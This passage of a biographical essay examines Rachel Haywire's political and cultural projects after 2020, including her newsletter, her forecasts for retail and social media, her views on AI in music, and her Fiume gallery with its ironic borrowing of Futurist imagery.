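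On surveillance, Haywire was more resigned. She said many transhumanists had spoken out against Istvan's position, and she expected the argument to go on. But she thought people more powerful than the whole movement would watch everyone whatever transhumanists decided. She advised transhumanists to push back as much as possible and build their own technology, while preparing for "ultimate surveillance". She didn't propose a law against surveillance or say what the technology would be.

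Haywire's ideal world was a "VR empire of the mind", where people could build their dreams and walk through them in the first person. She also described choosing a government as "almost like simulations". Virtual worlds would solve the problem of moving, because changing worlds would cost almost nothing, but they would make surveillance worse, because whoever runs the computers could record everything a person does there.

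### An anarchist who wants arts funding

Haywire also wanted the government to fund transgressive art, which seems to conflict with her anarchism. Clarke asked her about the funding and the anarchism separately, but never about the conflict. She argued for the funding by saying that underground artists have an "internal fire" that creates new groups and eventually whole civilizations. That is a reason to value the artists, but it doesn't explain why the state should support them.

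The two positions can be reconciled. In her world of competing governments, one government could tax its residents to fund noise bands, and anyone who objected could live under another. She might also think that as long as the present government collects taxes, it could spend some of them on better art. Her anarchism seems to have been mainly an objection to centralization. Clarke says she cared deeply about a universal basic income, which would normally need a state to pay it.

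The practical problem is harder to solve, because whoever decides which art is transgressive enough to fund answers to politicians. In 1990 the head of the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts agency, vetoed grants that a peer panel had recommended for four performance artists whose work dealt frankly with sex and the body. Congress then told the agency to consider "general standards of decency", and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1998.

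Haywire complained to Clarke about people who stick to the books and make "the same type of sponsored art". A grant programme would tend to produce more such art, because applicants learn what the panel likes. A basic income would suit her purpose better, since artists could live on it without asking anyone to approve their work. Her examples of transgressive artists, Marilyn Manson and Kiss, sold millions of records without a government grant.

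## Salons, the newsletter and the gallery project since 2020

Haywire seems to have moved from San Francisco to New York soon after her campaign. She was still in San Francisco when Clarke interviewed her, but by July 2020 The Jim Rutt Show introduced her as an author and entrepreneur based in New York City. She is not known to have organized anything there on the scale of the festival. Her New York projects have been salons, a newsletter and a gallery. These cost less than the festival, which needed machines trucked down from Petaluma.

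### Elixir Salon

Haywire's first salon in New York, a hosted gathering for conversation, was Elixir Salon. She discussed it with Jim Rutt in July 2020, so it had started by then. The city was just coming out of its first pandemic lockdown and meeting in person was difficult, so my guess is that Elixir may have begun online. There is no known account of an evening there, and it is unclear who came or whether they paid.

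The episode also covered GameB, a network of people trying to design a replacement for the present social order, and The Stoa, an online venue for philosophical conversation that Peter Limberg had started that spring. Rutt and Haywire discussed Slate Star Codex as well, a blog with many readers in the circle around her old employer, the Singularity Institute. These subjects give some idea of her social circle, which still overlapped with her old one after she moved to the other coast.

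### *The Cultural Futurist*

Haywire publishes the newsletter *The Cultural Futurist* on Substack. Reletter, a directory for advertisers, lists it as a weekly with 104 issues and says it offers "visions of the future from a cultural lens". Some of it is free, and readers pay for the rest.

The newsletter was running by the second half of 2023. Haywire advertised memberships at the end of an essay that mentions Threads, which Meta launched in July of that year, and refers to 2024 as the future. At a weekly pace, 104 issues would take two years. But the newest issue in Reletter's directory was five months old, so either she had paused or the directory had not been updated.

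The four most recent issues on Reletter are mostly about culture, and none looks like a forecast, despite the newsletter's name. One is about her gallery, one belongs to a series called "Culture and Couture Brief", and one is a "Letter to a Young Influencer". The fourth is a conversation with Johnson Riggs, whom she introduces as "a philosopher-king in exile disguised as a novelist". She calls his dystopian novel *Pandemonia* a satire of COVID.

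### "My Predictions for the Near Future"

In her 2023 essay *My Predictions for the Near Future*, Haywire gave dates for most of her forecasts, which many futurists avoid doing. She wrote that by 2026, 95% of shops would be pop-ups, temporary shops that often open for only a few days or weeks. Interintellect, a company that hosts salons, republished the essay.

She reasoned that buildings were getting more expensive and regulations more burdensome, so a long commitment to one location would be less and less worthwhile. A temporary shop would also give customers a reason to hurry. She also thought that people surrounded by digital media and artificial intelligence would crave in-person contact, which brands and influencers could sell them. She compared the change to the shift from indoor malls to outdoor shopping centres, and pictured "farmers markets on a massive scale".

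The forecast was wrong by a very wide margin. The United States has about a million shops, so 95% of them would be about 950,000 pop-ups. The exact share is hard to estimate because official retail statistics don't list pop-ups separately, but in December 2026 supermarkets, pharmacies and clothing chains still trade from the same buildings year after year. The forecast could hardly have come true even if every retailer had agreed with Haywire, because commercial leases often last five or ten years, and a shop that signed one in 2022 would still be paying rent.

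Her argument about urgency also fails at that scale. People hurry to a pop-up because it is unusual. If nearly every shop were temporary, customers would get used to it, and those buying everyday goods such as toothpaste would mostly be annoyed. Her argument about rent is better and helps explain why pop-ups suit fashion labels, product launches and small galleries.

She also expected speakeasies, the hidden bars of the Prohibition era, to start making a comeback in 2025. She predicted that surveillance, crime and inequality would make public places so unpleasant that people would socialize in private clubs instead, and that public life would not return for at least a decade. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the pop-ups, which need crowds of strangers to walk in.

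Haywire was more perceptive about social media. While others argued over whether Threads, Mastodon or Bluesky would replace Twitter, she thought conversation was breaking up into thousands of small group chats. But she also predicted that in 2024 one of the largest technology companies would release a simplified version of the chat service Discord, with a name like Fed or Lore. No such app is known to have appeared. She added that Meta would try to build a copy into Threads. Meta did add group chats to Threads in 2025, which is about as close as the essay comes to a correct prediction.

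She wrote that by 2027 social media platforms would turn into live events with augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the physical world. Her models were Meow Wolf, a company that builds walk-through art installations, and the touring Van Gogh exhibitions. She also predicted that about 85% of the population would leave digital social media completely. The first prediction has a year left, but billions of people still use social media and show no sign of leaving. If they did leave, the pop-ups would lose their expected customers, who were people following the brands on Threads.

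Haywire's last prediction was that in 2025 the suicide of a celebrity who could not get necessary medication would lead governments to loosen restrictions on controlled substances. No such reform is known.

She gave no method for either percentage. She ended the essay by offering free trial memberships "as a drive to increase engagement", and a claim that 95% of shops are about to change gets more attention than one about 5%. The essay got her an interview, Team Futurism's *Rachel Haywire's Predictions for the Near Future*. The forecasts also favoured her own work. She had been hosting a salon since 2020, and she predicted that in 2027 the founders of speakeasies would become "experience-producers" who turn their club members into performers.

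### AI as a tool for drafts

In November 2024, Razib Khan asked Haywire whether AI would abolish the artist. According to his notes for Unsupervised Learning, she saw AI as a tool for making drafts, which artists would have to rework until the drafts reflected human creativity "rather than just some averaged algorithm". The wording may be Khan's rather than hers.

She had tried AI in her own industrial music, with mixed success. It is unclear which programs she used or what went wrong. A music generator learns from a huge number of recordings and tends to produce something typical of them unless someone steers it elsewhere, which makes it a poor starting point for a genre that values harshness and surprise.

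The same problem makes it risky to use AI for first drafts. A draft settles much of a song's structure, tempo and mood, and an artist who only polishes it may leave the average choices in place. The risk depends on how much Haywire intends to reshape the drafts. Music generators have improved since 2024, so her mixed results may be out of date, although a more polished track can still be average.

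AI had a different role in her predictions essay, where she listed it with digital media among the "disembodied worlds" that would make people want to meet in person. The two views are compatible, because live performances may become more valuable if software makes recordings and images easy to produce. That would benefit Haywire as an event organizer. She has made no known statement on the risks or governance of AI in 2025 or 2026.

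### The complaint about Dimes Square

Haywire told Khan that the best-known people in Dimes Square produced very little art. Dimes Square is a small area of Manhattan's Lower East Side that gave its name to a scene of writers, podcasters and actors in the early 2020s. *Red Scare*, the podcast Khachiyan co-hosts, is closely associated with the scene. Haywire complained in particular that the scene had almost no music and that its members concentrated on their online personas.

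She was hardly a neutral critic, since she was about to compete with these people for an audience. The scene had produced at least some work. Matthew Gasda's play *Dimes Square*, a satire of the people in it, opened in 2022. The singer known as The Dare, whom music journalists often linked to the neighbourhood, had released his first album two months before Khan's episode came out. *Rebels with a religious cause*, a June 2024 Christian Science Monitor report on lower Manhattan's conservative avant-garde, describes about 300 people packing a literary salon called Earth to hear the young novelist Jordan Castro. It also pictures an artist, Salomé, who sings, teaches music and plays the organ at a church in the East Village.

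The complaint is more convincing as one about proportion. Outsiders heard far more about the scene's parties and podcasts than about its novels, and Haywire could reasonably say that its fame had outgrown its art. Her answer was to open a gallery that would double as an event space and put art above politics and internet celebrity. But Unsupervised Learning describes the gallery as a place for artists free of "mainstream or 'woke' cultural sensibilities", which is a partly political way of choosing them.

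### Fiume

She called the gallery Fiume, after the Adriatic port that is now Rijeka in Croatia. The Italian poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized the city with a force of nationalist soldiers in September 1919 and ruled it for more than a year, until the Italian government drove him out. His constitution made music a basic institution of the state. This history would probably appeal to Haywire as an industrial musician who wants the world to have more governments.

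Haywire explained the name in Mundane Magazine's *Art World Disruptor Rachel Haywire to Celebrate Gallery Pop Up in NYC*, an admiring preview and interview from May 2025. She called the original Fiume a "micro-nation" and said people today would consider it a network state, a term for an online community that aims to acquire territory and recognition. She called the gallery her "breakaway art nation". She did not mention fascism, but Orup points out that D'Annunzio influenced Mussolini and that Marinetti co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto in the year D'Annunzio took the city.

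Orup attended the project's first public event on 9 January 2025, when Haywire hosted a combined "Manifesto Salon" and gallery pre-launch party in a Brooklyn church. She held it under the name of the National Futurist Party, which differs by one word from Mussolini's National Fascist Party and is probably also a pun on "party" as a social event. With Donald Trump due to take office eleven days after the salon, she advertised Fiume as a home for "a new rising class of artists for the regime ahead".

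A few dozen people ate and drank, and those who felt brave enough read manifestos aloud from a balustrade. The writer Nic Dolinger gave a humorous speech about annexing Greenland and compared the evening to an early punk show where everyone in the audience went on to start a band. Someone joined by video to read the Dadaist Manifesto, a product of the left, and the screen froze. One man read from the Book of Jeremiah, which he called the only manifesto the others would ever need.

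Orup thought the crowd was, on average, further to the right than the one at the *Red Scare* panel he had come from, and also less white. One person told him they had voted for Kamala Harris. Another performed, in a beer-hall voice, an anti-Nazi speech by Franz von Papen, the conservative politician who had helped Hitler into power and later had second thoughts. It is hard to infer a shared political position from these details, and nothing Orup describes shows that Haywire had dropped her earlier hostility to Nazis. But she had moved from asking whether the Futurists deserved their reputation to borrowing their names and slogans, and she seems to have relied on irony to distance herself from the politics.

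Irony of that kind makes it hard to put art first. Most of what Orup describes is political comedy. The visual art consisted of a catalogue with work by Alexander Adams and a video address by Giovanni Pennacchietti, a Canadian painter whom Orup also calls a "shit-poster" on X. Pennacchietti had painted one of Trump's security guards standing in a wheat field because he thought it was "a poetic image". Orup mentions no music. Judging by this one evening, Haywire's scene drew a smaller crowd than Dimes Square and had the same faults she saw there.

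The plan for the gallery's opening was closer to what she had told Khan. The plan was for a one-night pop-up in Chelsea, Manhattan's main gallery district, on 10 May 2025, with live music, performance art and a "dark cabaret". Mundane Magazine illustrated its preview with work credited to Adams, Pennacchietti, Lordess Foudre, Skinless Frank and Haywire. She complained that Chelsea had become "a showroom of safe bets and predictable provocations", and said she was looking for "vitalists and visionaries" regardless of their credentials.

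Mundane promises in the introduction that Fiume will shatter the elitism of the art world, but a few questions later Haywire says "Fiume is not afraid to be elitist" and describes it as an aristocracy that doesn't ask for inclusion. She objects to how the present elite chooses its members, which she thinks is by connections and inoffensiveness. She wants to choose by talent and conviction, as galleries generally claim to do already. Fiume is also very different from the affordable version of TED she wanted in 2011.

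When Mundane asked how she would balance risk with making a living, she said that Fiume had no competition "because everyone else is too afraid". A lack of competitors can also mean a lack of buyers, and she gave no prices or sales and named no patrons. She planned to open a permanent space next, an "aesthetic command center", followed by residencies, media projects and pop-ups in other countries. A long commitment to a building in Manhattan was a bad investment by the reasoning of her own predictions essay.

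The Chelsea pop-up is her most recent activity with a firm date. She appears to have written about the project afterwards in an undated issue of the newsletter, "Fiume Gallery: A Dark Theater Experiment". There is no known independent review of the night, and no sign that the permanent gallery has opened.
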